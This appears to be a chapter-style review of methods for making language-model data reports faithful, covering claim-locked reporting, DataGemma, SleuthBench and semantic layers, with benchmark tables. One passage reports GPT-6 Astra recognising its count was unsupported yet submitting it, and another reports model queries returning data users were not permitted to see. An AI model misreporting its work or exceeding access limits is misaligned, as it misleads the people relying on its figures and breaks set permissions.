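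Overstated and unsupported claims are common in summaries of research. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials, with instructions to use only the trial record. One annotator scored 51 items on six criteria, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average was 2.73 for statistical claims, 2.29 for the accuracy of numbers and 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims. The averages are rough because one annotator scored a small sample, but the last is well below the other two.

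*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared summaries of 100 medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries written by people. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times higher in the models' summaries. For the shop, such a conclusion would be "sales rise in the third quarter" instead of "sales rose in the third quarter of 2025". Newer models have since replaced the three in the study. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests one cause, since the models it tested rated such general statements more highly than scientists and laypeople did.

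### Locking a claim about 10,041 connections

Claim-locked reporting uses code to settle the findings, numbers, directions and strength of wording before the model writes. Fan and colleagues explain it with a study of obesity and the brain. Functional MRI records activity across the brain, and two regions count as connected if their activity tends to rise and fall together. Their atlas divides the brain into 246 regions, which makes 246 × 245 / 2 = 30,135 pairs. They compared the strength of each pair's connection between 248 obese people and 180 people of normal weight.

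The process starts with an evidence record of results that a statistical program has already computed. After adjustment for demographic characteristics and a standard correction for false positives, 10,041 pairs, a third of the total, differed between the two groups. When a second analysis also adjusted for body mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by the square of height, only 8 pairs still differed.

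The drop occurs because the researchers formed the groups by BMI, with people at 30 or more in one group and people below 25 in the other. The group label is therefore a coarse version of BMI, and it adds almost nothing once the analysis includes BMI itself. Obesity may still be linked to brain connections, but the 10,041 differences cannot be called an effect of obesity independent of BMI. A report that gave only the first number would state it correctly but misrepresent what it means.

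A program called the claim builder turns the record into a ledger, the list of claims that the report may make. This is the entry for the drop:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | The analyses before and after adjusting for BMI |
| Numbers | 10,041; 8; 99.9% |
| Direction | Absorbed after adjustment for BMI |
| Risk | The group label comes from the variable being adjusted for |
| Allowed strength | Cautious |
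| Forbidden phrases | "independent obesity effect", "obesity-specific mechanism" |

The entry is like a data fact with extra fields for its source and for how strongly a writer may state the claim. One claim contains both counts, so the fixed part of the report cannot print the first without the second. The builder creates a claim only when each required field points to a result in the record. A claim that obesity causes the differences would never enter the ledger, because nothing in the record supports it.

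A second program, the risk auditor, checks each claim against a list of known problems in the field. For brain imaging, the list includes head movement during the scan, which can create false differences, and testing an effect on the same data that suggested it. The auditor only attaches warnings. A third program, the policy controller, acts on them with a rule that can weaken the wording but never strengthen it. In effect,

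final strength = min(initial strength, limit for risk 1, limit for risk 2, …)

so an extra warning can only make the report more cautious. If the strength falls to "forbidden", the claim drops out of the report. The initial strength depends on how well earlier research supports the claim. A language model helps to make that judgment once, and the software then freezes it for every run.

A fixed renderer prints the numbers, tables and directions from the ledger. SymGen also prints stored values, but lets the model pick the field. In claim-locked reporting, the model writes only short connecting paragraphs, with instructions such as not to describe the group label as an effect separate from BMI. The forbidden phrases are also given to the model as instructions, so it could still use them or overstate the result in another way.

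### Seven ways to write the same report

Fan and colleagues compared claim locking with six other methods. All seven received the same evidence record, and two models did the writing, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other methods were:

- free-form writing from the record;
- the same with detailed instructions to be faithful;
- a fixed output structure;
- retrieval, in which the model must cite numbered blocks of the record;
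- a verifier, in which a second pass corrects the first draft;
- a hybrid template, in which the model picks the values and findings that fill the slots, and code prints them.

In the first test, each method wrote 20 brain-imaging reports on the 428 people above and on 712 adults from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection of brain scans. In the second, each method wrote 800 reports, four on each of 200 findings from *Evidence Inference 2.0* (2020), a public dataset about clinical trials. The record for each finding includes the treatment, comparison and outcome, a passage with the figures, and a label for the direction of the effect. *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019) introduced the dataset's first version, which medical doctors annotated.

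The main measure was reproducibility, the overlap between the numbers printed in repeated runs on the same record:

reproducibility = numbers in both reports / numbers in either report

Suppose one report on the shop contains the numbers 1,687, 17.0 and 455, and the next contains 1,687, 17.0 and 421.75. Together they contain four different numbers and share two, so the score is 50%. For the brain reports, a program also counted sentences that used words such as "robust", "causal" or "conclusive" without a hedge such as "may". For the trials, a reviewer counted reversed directions in a smaller set of reports.

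| Method | Reproducibility, brain reports | Reproducibility, trial reports | Overstrong sentences per brain report | Reversed directions, trial reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 32.3% | 74.7% | 2.95 | 12.0% |
| Faithfulness instructions | 26.0% | 85.9% | 1.95 | 8.9% |
| Fixed structure | 22.0% | 90.0% | 1.85 | 11.2% |
| Retrieval | 24.1% | 73.2% | 1.50 | 5.6% |
| Verifier | 15.2% | 74.8% | 2.75 | 10.1% |
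| Hybrid template | 61.1% | 79.5% | 2.25 | 14.3% |
| Claim-locked | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.75 | 0.0% |

Claim locking beat the hybrid template by 37.4 points on the brain reports and 20.5 points on the trials. The interval for the first gain is wide, from 15.1 to 59.7 points, because there were few brain reports. The second runs from 17.8 to 23.1. Fixing only the output structure also beat the hybrid template on the trials, reaching 90.0%, probably because each report was short and contained few numbers, so little could vary. The verifier did worst on the brain reports because its second pass added new numbers to a draft that already varied.

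Fan and colleagues also tested the parts separately. In the version closest to an ordinary data-fact prompt, the model received the ledger and wrote everything itself, including the numbers. Reproducibility was 85.0% on the brain reports and 90.3% on the trials, well above the hybrid template on both. Adding the fixed renderer raised it to 98.0% and 100%. The risk auditor and policy controller barely changed reproducibility, but they cut overstrong sentences in the brain reports from 1.40 to 0.75. Deciding the findings in advance helped even when the model copied the numbers itself, but the wording needed separate control.

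### What the reviewers found

The reversed directions in the table come from an audit of 120 reports per method, in which the reviewer did not know which method had written each report. The hybrid template reversed 17 directions and free-form writing reversed 14. Claim locking reversed none, although 4 of its reports gave no clear direction. A second reviewer labelled 50 of the reports and agreed with the first on 49.

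The 120 reports describe only 30 findings, each written up four times, so the hybrid template's 17 reversals could come from as few as five findings. The zero for claim locking follows largely from its design, because the dataset's direction label goes into the ledger and the renderer prints it. The other six rows are more informative because they show that two large recent models often reversed a direction despite having the same record.

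For the brain reports, four blinded reviewers counted overstrong wording and unsupported content in matching extracts. On average, they found 2.55 cases of overstrong wording per report in free-form writing, 1.85 in the hybrid template and 0.60 in claim-locked reports. For unsupported content, the averages were 1.65, 2.33 and 0.53. The reviewers belonged to the research team, so they may have recognised their own system's fixed wording. The connecting sentences are also not fully controlled, since claim-locked reports still had about one case of unsupported content for every two reports.

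To check the trial reports for invented numbers, a program flagged any number it could not match to the record. It flagged 181 numbers in the claim-locked reports and 89 in the hybrid template's. Fan and colleagues inspected the flags by hand and found that all 181 in the claim-locked reports were harmless, mostly details such as metadata from outside the quoted passage. Unsupported statistical results appeared in 2.5% of the hybrid template's reports and 5.9% of the free-form ones.

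Claim locking scored lowest on FActScore, an automatic measure of faithfulness that splits a text into small facts and checks each against the source. It scored 0.552, while the other methods scored 0.770 to 0.856. But FActScore gave a perfect score to a free-form report that reversed the result, because the numbers appeared in the source, and 0 to a claim-locked report that correctly described a rise from 2.77 to 5.76. Two examples cannot explain the whole gap, but they are a good reason not to rely on FActScore to check whether a report gets the direction of a result right.

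Claim locking was also the cheapest method in a comparison of four on the brain reports with DeepSeek:

| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 20,603 | 5,432 | 112 seconds |
| Hybrid template | 21,213 | 7,069 | 124 seconds |
| Verifier | 44,434 | 16,687 | 295 seconds |
| Claim-locked | 12,482 | 4,209 | 77 seconds |

The model has less to read and write because code does the rest. These figures leave out the effort of writing the rules, which is probably the larger part of the work for anyone who needs only a few reports.

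### Stable reports can be wrong

A program that printed the same wrong report every time would score 100% for reproducibility. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this, and that a system printing from a ledger should score high. They regard its lead over the hybrid template as the real result, but that lead also comes partly from the design, because the template has a model choose the findings again on each run. An organisation could save the model's first choice and reuse it, which would make the template's reports on the same data just as stable.

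The measure also treats two numbers as equal if they differ by up to 5%, so the shop's miscopied 398 would match the correct 389. The program that flags unsupported numbers has the same tolerance and would pass the 398 too. Reproducibility ignores words, so a report that sales rose 17.0% and a report that they fell 17.0% would match perfectly.

*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) shows that a model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a fixed table of gene statistics and asked each model ten times for the top 20 genes among borderline cases. Each model returned an identical list every time. Gemini's list matched the correct one perfectly, but GPT-5.2's scored only 0.14 for overlap with it and Claude's scored 0. In another task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table. Claude's complete failures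 could mean that the table did not reach it in a usable form, but either way, consistent answers were not necessarily correct.

*AIRepr* (2025), which Claire Jin co-wrote, offers some evidence on the other side. It tested pairs of models on 1,032 data analysis tasks and found that more reproducible analyses were also more accurate. An analysis counted as reproducible if a second model could redo it, which requires a clear and complete method, whereas a model can repeat an answer without one.

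A wrong evidence record is a more serious problem, because claim locking reproduces its errors. If the analysis had skipped the adjustment for BMI, the ledger would have contained 10,041 and no warning. The record may also vary between runs if a language model does the analysis. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models write code for the same analysis of government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, 480 times in all. Runs with identical settings gave different estimates, even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness. Most of the variation came from data preparation, such as how the code sorted records or treated missing values. Most runs found no significant relationship, as did a human analyst, but a few could have led to the opposite conclusion.

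*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) asked models whether artificial data showed that investment returns were predictable. Three runs on the same data all agreed in 70% to 85% of samples for three recent models, but in at most 45% for Qwen3-32B. Instructions can also bias the analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with opposing prior beliefs often drew opposing conclusions from the same data. Locking the claims after such an analysis would make one of these conclusions look settled.

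### What the fixed ledger gives up

Like a Satyrn blueprint, a ledger covers only the types of claim someone planned for. If a flood caused the shop's sales to collapse for one week, and no claim type covered single weeks, the report would leave out the most important event of the year. EpiNarrate searches for surprising facts, whereas a fixed ledger consistently omits those its claim types don't cover. Fan and colleagues did not compare the contents with what an expert would choose, so their results show that the selection is stable but not whether it is good.

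The trial test left out findings of no significant difference because they have no direction, so a reviewer cannot judge whether a report has reversed it. Such findings are common in medicine, and a model could easily report one as a weak benefit. Fan and colleagues say the ledger would need a neutral state that forbids any wording that implies the treatment works.

Each new subject also needs its own claim types, list of names and risk rules. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of automatic writing for Wikipedia, describes the same trade-off in older template systems, which give strong control over the facts but fail on cases outside their rules. Language models may reduce the work of building the fixed part. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), models wrote 16 programs, one per subject area, that turn records into sentences, while an earlier system needed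 more than 113,000 rules for the same dataset. A person who knows the field would still have to decide which claims are risky.

### Checking words such as "most"

A program that compares digits can't check a word such as "most". Eida and colleagues could, because they used code to test each whole statement that a model made about their invented tables. A sentence with "most" is about a group R and a property S, and it is true if

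number of R with property S > ½ × number in R

Similar rules cover "all", "some" and "no". One model wrote that most patients over 60 in a small table had cholesterol above 200. The code correctly marked this false, because only three of the six patients over 60 were above 200, and "most" means more than half.

GPT-5.5 made up the tables, each with 15 rows and 5 to 10 columns, and each of the four models wrote the code to test its own statements:

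| Model | Statements that passed the test | Agreement with human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.3% | 91.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87.3% | 96.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.8% | 97.5% |

The annotators checked 30 tables per model. In 172 of the 211 cases where they disagreed with the code, the code had rejected a true statement, so the pass rates are probably somewhat too low. For example, one of Llama 3.1 8B's tests treated "most" as "all" and rejected "most employees have a performance rating of 4.0 or higher" because a single employee had 3.8. The rates also leave out tables for which a model failed to produce usable statements or code. For gpt-oss-20b, this happened on 22 of the 100 tables.

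A true statement can still mislead readers. gpt-oss-120b correctly wrote that all patients with a diastolic blood pressure of 91 were non-smokers, but only one patient had that reading. The formula also accepts "most" for 8 people out of 15, where many readers would expect a larger share. A claim ledger could prevent both problems by requiring a minimum group size and a higher threshold for "most".

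The study did not test "few" or "many", which have no agreed boundary. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that people in most of the languages it tested rank "a few", "some", "many" and "most" in that order. OpenAI's o4-mini used the same order, but another model, GLM-4.6V, rarely chose "many". An organisation would have to decide what share counts as "few" before it could check the word with code.

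Words for probability cause similar trouble, and computing the numbers first did not solve it. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of 100 simulated risk estimates, such as the chance of a flood. Each model picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. A score from 0 to 1 measured whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers and penalized models for phrases they never used.

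GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and its phrases closely matched the ranges that experts assign to them. Most of the small models did much worse. No model scored above 0.40 for certainty, and adding the computed values to the prompt improved neither score for any model. The certainty scores may be too harsh, because even the least certain estimates had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points, so there was little reason to choose "highly uncertain". The small models' poor likelihood scores are harder to justify. Given a probability of 0.85, a small model may still pick the wrong phrase, so it is safer to have code look up the phrase in a published scale, such as the one used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and include it in the data fact.

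## DataGemma and SleuthBench: models that write their own queries

With claim ledgers, blueprints and data facts, someone has to decide in advance what to compute. The main alternative is to let the model decide. When it needs a number, it writes a database query or a short program, and other software runs it and returns the result. The approach goes back to *PAL* (program-aided language models, 2022), in which a model solved word problems by writing Python code between its reasoning steps. A Python interpreter ran the code, so the model did not have to do the arithmetic.

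The interpreter's answer is as exact as a data fact, but nobody checks which cells and formula the model chose before the figure goes into the report.

### DataGemma: asking a store of public statistics

Google's DataGemma models write queries to Data Commons, a free store of public statistics from bodies such as the United Nations and national census offices. Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing When to Ask*, describe two ways of using it. In retrieval interleaved generation, the model answers a question from memory and then looks up its own figures:

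1. The model writes a figure and, beside it, a query in plain English for the same statistic, such as the share of the world's energy that comes from renewables.
2. Software splits the query into a statistic, a place and an operation, such as a ranking or a rate of change.
3. The software fits these parts into one of a small set of query templates and fetches the value from Data Commons.
4. The reader sees the fetched value and its source next to the model's figure.

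The queries are in plain English because Data Commons has millions of variables, and teaching a model all their names would have cost too much. The researchers trained two sizes of Gemma on about 400 annotated answers and then asked 101 test questions. These are the results for figures where Data Commons returned a value to compare:

| | 7 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
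| Figures compared | 366 | 114 |
| Data Commons value correct | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own figure correct | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

Most of the errors in the last row came from the software returning a related statistic instead of the one in the sentence, often because Data Commons did not have the right one. The returned numbers were still genuine and had official sources.

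Many queries returned nothing. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that 23–24% got a response, though the counts in their tables give 46% (366 values from 793 queries) and 28% (114 from 407). Queries failed most often because Data Commons lacked the data.

The other method, retrieval augmented generation, fetches the statistics before the model writes. A small trained Gemma model turns the user's question into several narrower ones, and Data Commons returns a table for each. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, then receives the question and all the tables, which averaged 38,000 tokens, with a maximum of 348,000.

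Gemini cited figures from the tables correctly about 99% of the time, across 210 claims with one version of the query-writing model and 190 with the other. Without the tables, it made only 28 statistical claims and got 39% of them right. The evaluators compared each figure with the fetched table, so the 99% measures only how accurately Gemini copied. A figure copied from a table about the wrong statistic would still count as correct.

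Gemini did worse when it drew conclusions from the figures, and only 72% to 76% of its conclusions were sound. Some left a country out of a top five, and one treated a median age of 35 as evidence of many young professionals and families. Only 24% to 29% of the 101 questions got an answer with statistics from Data Commons.

These results are outdated, since all the models date from 2024 or earlier. Data Commons also no longer depends on specially trained models. In September 2025 it released a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI agents to outside tools. *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) presents the statistics as a way to reduce made-up answers. Google has hosted a free version since February 2026, so an agent needs only a free key to connect (Moscoe, 2026, *Access public data insights faster*). Data Commons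 (2025) suggests uses such as a short report on income and diabetes in US counties.

### SleuthBench: finding a planted pattern with Python

Looking up a published statistic is simple, but an analyst often has a table and a vague question, and has to work out which calculation would answer it. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez et al., 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on this task.

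The researchers took six public tables, on subjects such as bike rentals, house prices and road traffic, cut each to 1,000 rows and planted patterns in them. For example, a program can change the outcome so that it peaks at a middle value of one column and falls on either side. A second program then checked that the pattern was detectable and that no other pattern in the table made the answer ambiguous. Planting the patterns meant that the researchers knew the right answers and that a model could not find them by remembering the original tables.

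Seventy combinations of table and question passed the checks. Each model answered every question twice, worded once in data-science terms (which column has an "inverted-U relationship" with the outcome) and once in business terms (which column has a "sweet spot"). The models could run Python on the table but had no other tools.

Data-quality questions asked about problems in the data, such as which label stood for missing values. Feature-contribution questions asked how the columns affected the outcome, such as which two had the strongest combined effect. The last column of the results table shows the scores when the models could also consult statistics the researchers had computed beforehand.

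| Model | Data quality, Python only | Feature contribution, Python only | All questions, Python only | All questions, with computed statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.6% | 18.8% | 50.7% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.2% | 29.7% | 59.3% | 75.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.5% | 45.3% | 67.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.9% | 34.4% | 60.7% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.5% | 51.6% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
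| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 71.9% | 80.0% | 82.1% |
| All six | 83.8% | 41.9% | 64.6% | 76.7% |

Python did the arithmetic in every case, so the low scores on feature contribution come mainly from the models' choice of analysis. When asked which two columns of the traffic table had the strongest combined effect, GPT-5.6 Luna compared several measures of interaction and picked weather description and month, but the correct pair was month and temperature.

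Business wording lowered accuracy on feature-contribution questions from 51.0% to 32.8%. Jia and colleagues suggest that the model first has to translate an everyday concern into one of many possible statistical tests. On data-quality questions, business wording raised accuracy slightly, from 80.7% to 86.8%.

The computed statistics included column summaries, correlations and fitted curves that showed how each column, and each pair of columns, affected the outcome. They raised accuracy on feature-contribution questions from 41.9% to 68.0% but left data-quality accuracy almost unchanged. On the business versions, the gain was 32.3 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model with Python alone, gained only 2.1 points overall.

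The fitted curves suit the planted patterns because most of the feature-contribution questions ask for the shape of one column's effect or for a pair of interacting columns, and the curves show both. General column statistics did little for TAP4LLM in Bolourani and colleagues' tests, so statistics that matched the questions less closely would probably help less here too.

### A correct sum of the wrong numbers

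A query that runs without an error message can still answer a different question from the one the manager asked. Suppose the shop keeps every order in a database, and the manager asks for sales in 2025. The right answer is $1,687 thousand. The database would add correctly in each of these cases:

| Mistake | What the query adds up | Reported sales |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | All orders, including $52 thousand of cancelled ones | $1,739 thousand |
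| Column | List prices instead of the discounted prices that customers paid | $1,874 thousand |
| Unit | The right orders, in a column that holds cents, read as dollars | $168.7 million |
| Definition | The financial year from April 2025, with $440 thousand from early 2026 | $1,715 thousand |
| Repeated rows | Orders matched to payments, so $118 thousand paid in two instalments counts twice | $1,805 thousand |

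The manager might notice that $168.7 million is wrong, but the other four wrong totals look as exact as the correct one, and the model would present them just as fluently. Proof-Carrying Numbers would not catch these errors, because the printed figure would match the query's result.

Leading models make the same kinds of mistake on realistic databases. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 questions about a sample retail company. The database recorded each product's stock every day, and the models often added up all the days, giving totals about 1,000 times too large. They also took "sales" from the wrong table and counted "last quarter" back from today, although the data ended in 2009.

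A faulty query can also give the right answer by luck. If the shop had no cancelled orders in 2025, a query without the filter would return the correct $1,687 thousand, and the mistake would appear only in a later year with cancelled orders. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, measured how often this happens with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 100 database questions. When the model wrote queries directly, it answered 20 questions correctly, but 11 of those 20 queries failed their checks. The checks compare each query with a reference, so they may have rejected some valid alternatives, but a test of the answers alone would have counted all 20 as successes.

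### The strongest models with code tools

Tests by Song and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues showed that leading models using Python do very well when the data are clean and the question specifies exactly what to compute. Models score much lower when they also have to interpret instructions or find what they need in a company's data.

In *MBABench-2.0*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 agents, including versions of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to build 101 financial spreadsheets from scratch. The best agent got the numbers right 59% of the time on tasks of medium difficulty and above, and 45% of the time on the hardest tasks. One wrong answer fails the whole task, and a single task can have 130 questions.

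For the 12 agents based on Claude and GPT models, 85% of the wrong spreadsheets came from misreading the instructions or from poor professional judgment, and only 13% from mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet. Some agents paid a full month's salary twice a month. Others compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that left it out. For the eight weaker agents, 52% of the wrong spreadsheets came from misreading or poor judgment and 47% from building or delivery mistakes. Technical errors were therefore a much smaller share of the stronger models' errors, most of which a calculator can't prevent.

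*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati et al., 2026) tested 14 models available in September 2026 on data from a simulated New York food delivery company, with 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. The 210 tasks include dashboards, accounts, forecasts and fraud detection. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, solving 34.8% of the tasks and scoring an average of 59.5 out of 100. It averaged 90.0 on financial tasks and 35.3 on forecasts, so its overall average understates how well it handles ordinary financial figures.

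A model can count database records exactly and still give the wrong answer. In one Argo-Bench task, models had to find how many location reports the couriers' app had sent each month. The app sends one every half hour while a courier is idle, but the database keeps only one an hour. In 46 of the 47 completed runs, the count was wrong for every month. GPT-6 Astra identified the gap and wrote that its count did not establish the number sent, but submitted the count anyway. Across all 14 models, about two thirds of the dashboard tables that had the right structure scored zero for their values.

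*BuySideFlow* (2026), which tests investment research using database queries and Python, found a similarly low rate, with 27.0% of 3,672 runs passing. The best of nine combinations of model and software reached 36.8%.

Clear definitions help even the best models. In another Argo-Bench task, models had to cut $9.6 million from couriers' bonuses. The company pays these bonuses to avoid even higher pay at busy times, but GPT-6 Astra cut them where they bought the fewest hours of work. Its plan was statistically careful but would have lost money. When the prompt stated the purpose of the bonuses and pointed to some relevant data, the average score across models and settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7.

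Rumiantsau and Fokeev found the same with a document of about 2,200 tokens that defined the retail company's measures. The document raised accuracy from 50.5% to 67.7% for Opus 4.7, from 46.5% to 68.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 45.5% to 68.7% for GPT-5.4. Both researchers work for Cube, which sells software for managing such definitions. The models had one attempt and could not inspect the result, so an agent would probably score higher. The comparison is still informative because each model answered the same questions with and without the document.

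### When prepared facts are still worth the work

The case for preparing facts in advance is clearest for monthly reports. Suppose a model writes a new query for each report and gets it right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all twelve reports in a year will be right with probability 0.95¹², or 54%. If a person instead checks one query and saves it for reuse, they only have to get it right once.

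New queries can also make a report show changes that never happened. The shop's sales fell 5.3%, from $455 thousand in the third quarter to $431 thousand in the fourth. If the fourth-quarter query mistakenly included $30 thousand of cancelled orders, the report would show sales of $461 thousand, a rise of 1.3%.

Cui and Alexander, who found this kind of variation between runs, recommend running an analysis several times and looking at the spread of results. This makes sense for research but is an awkward way to produce a sales total. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that independent AI runs on the same data frequently reached opposite conclusions, even after a separate AI auditor removed clearly faulty analyses.

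Agreed definitions are another reason. Companies can store them in a semantic layer, a catalogue of approved measures such as "sales, excluding cancelled orders". The model picks a measure from the catalogue and fixed software writes the query. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, compared this with letting the model write its own query, on 11 insurance questions that each model answered 20 times:

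| Model | Model writes the query | Model picks an approved measure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.1% | 100.0% |

Ganz and Perigaud work for dbt Labs, which makes the semantic layer they tested, and their test had only 11 questions. Their point about how the two methods fail is more convincing than the scores. Queries that the model writes tend to fail by returning a plausible wrong number, while the semantic layer fails with an error message, which a writer would not mistake for a result.

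Putting definitions in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow them. In *GROUND*, Pillai (2026) gave a model exact definitions of a car retailer's measures, but on 35–47% of the questions its queries still returned data that the user was not allowed to see. Adding the access rules, checking each query against all the rules and sending failures back to the model eliminated the violations but used about five times as many tokens. The zero is partly a result of the scoring, which used the same checks that the system uses to correct its queries.

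Prepared rules also let an organisation use a smaller model. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model with fixed rules and checks scored 23.7 points higher on 80 artificial tasks than a 32-billion-parameter model that wrote queries from a plain prompt. Each correct answer also cost 71% less. The evidence is weak because the interval for the gain includes zero when Lee accounts for the similarity between tasks. The small model gave no wrong numbers on answerable questions, but it answered 13 questions that it should have refused or asked about.

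An auditor needs to know where a figure came from. A saved query shows this, but a query written by a model is lost unless the software keeps it. Dutta and Moharir propose that the software store a short record of the tables, filters, grouping, formula and assumptions behind each answer. For the shop's total, the record would show whether the query left out cancelled orders, and a reviewer could rerun the query on the same data. Although someone still has to read these records, they make model-written queries much easier to defend.

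Prepared facts are a poor choice for questions nobody foresaw, such as which products lost the most sales in the week of a flood. A model that can query a shop's orders can look up the answer. Ganz and Perigaud recommend model-written queries for this kind of exploration. Their semantic layer could not answer three of the 11 questions until they added three tables to the project.

For a single report on a small, clean table, the preparation may take more work than it saves. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain of 2.1 points in SleuthBench suggests that the strongest models often find the right analysis on their own, at least when the table has 1,000 rows and clear column names. The manager should still read the query, or ask someone who can, before relying on the answer. If the same question comes up again next month, whoever checked the query can save it and turn its result into a data fact.
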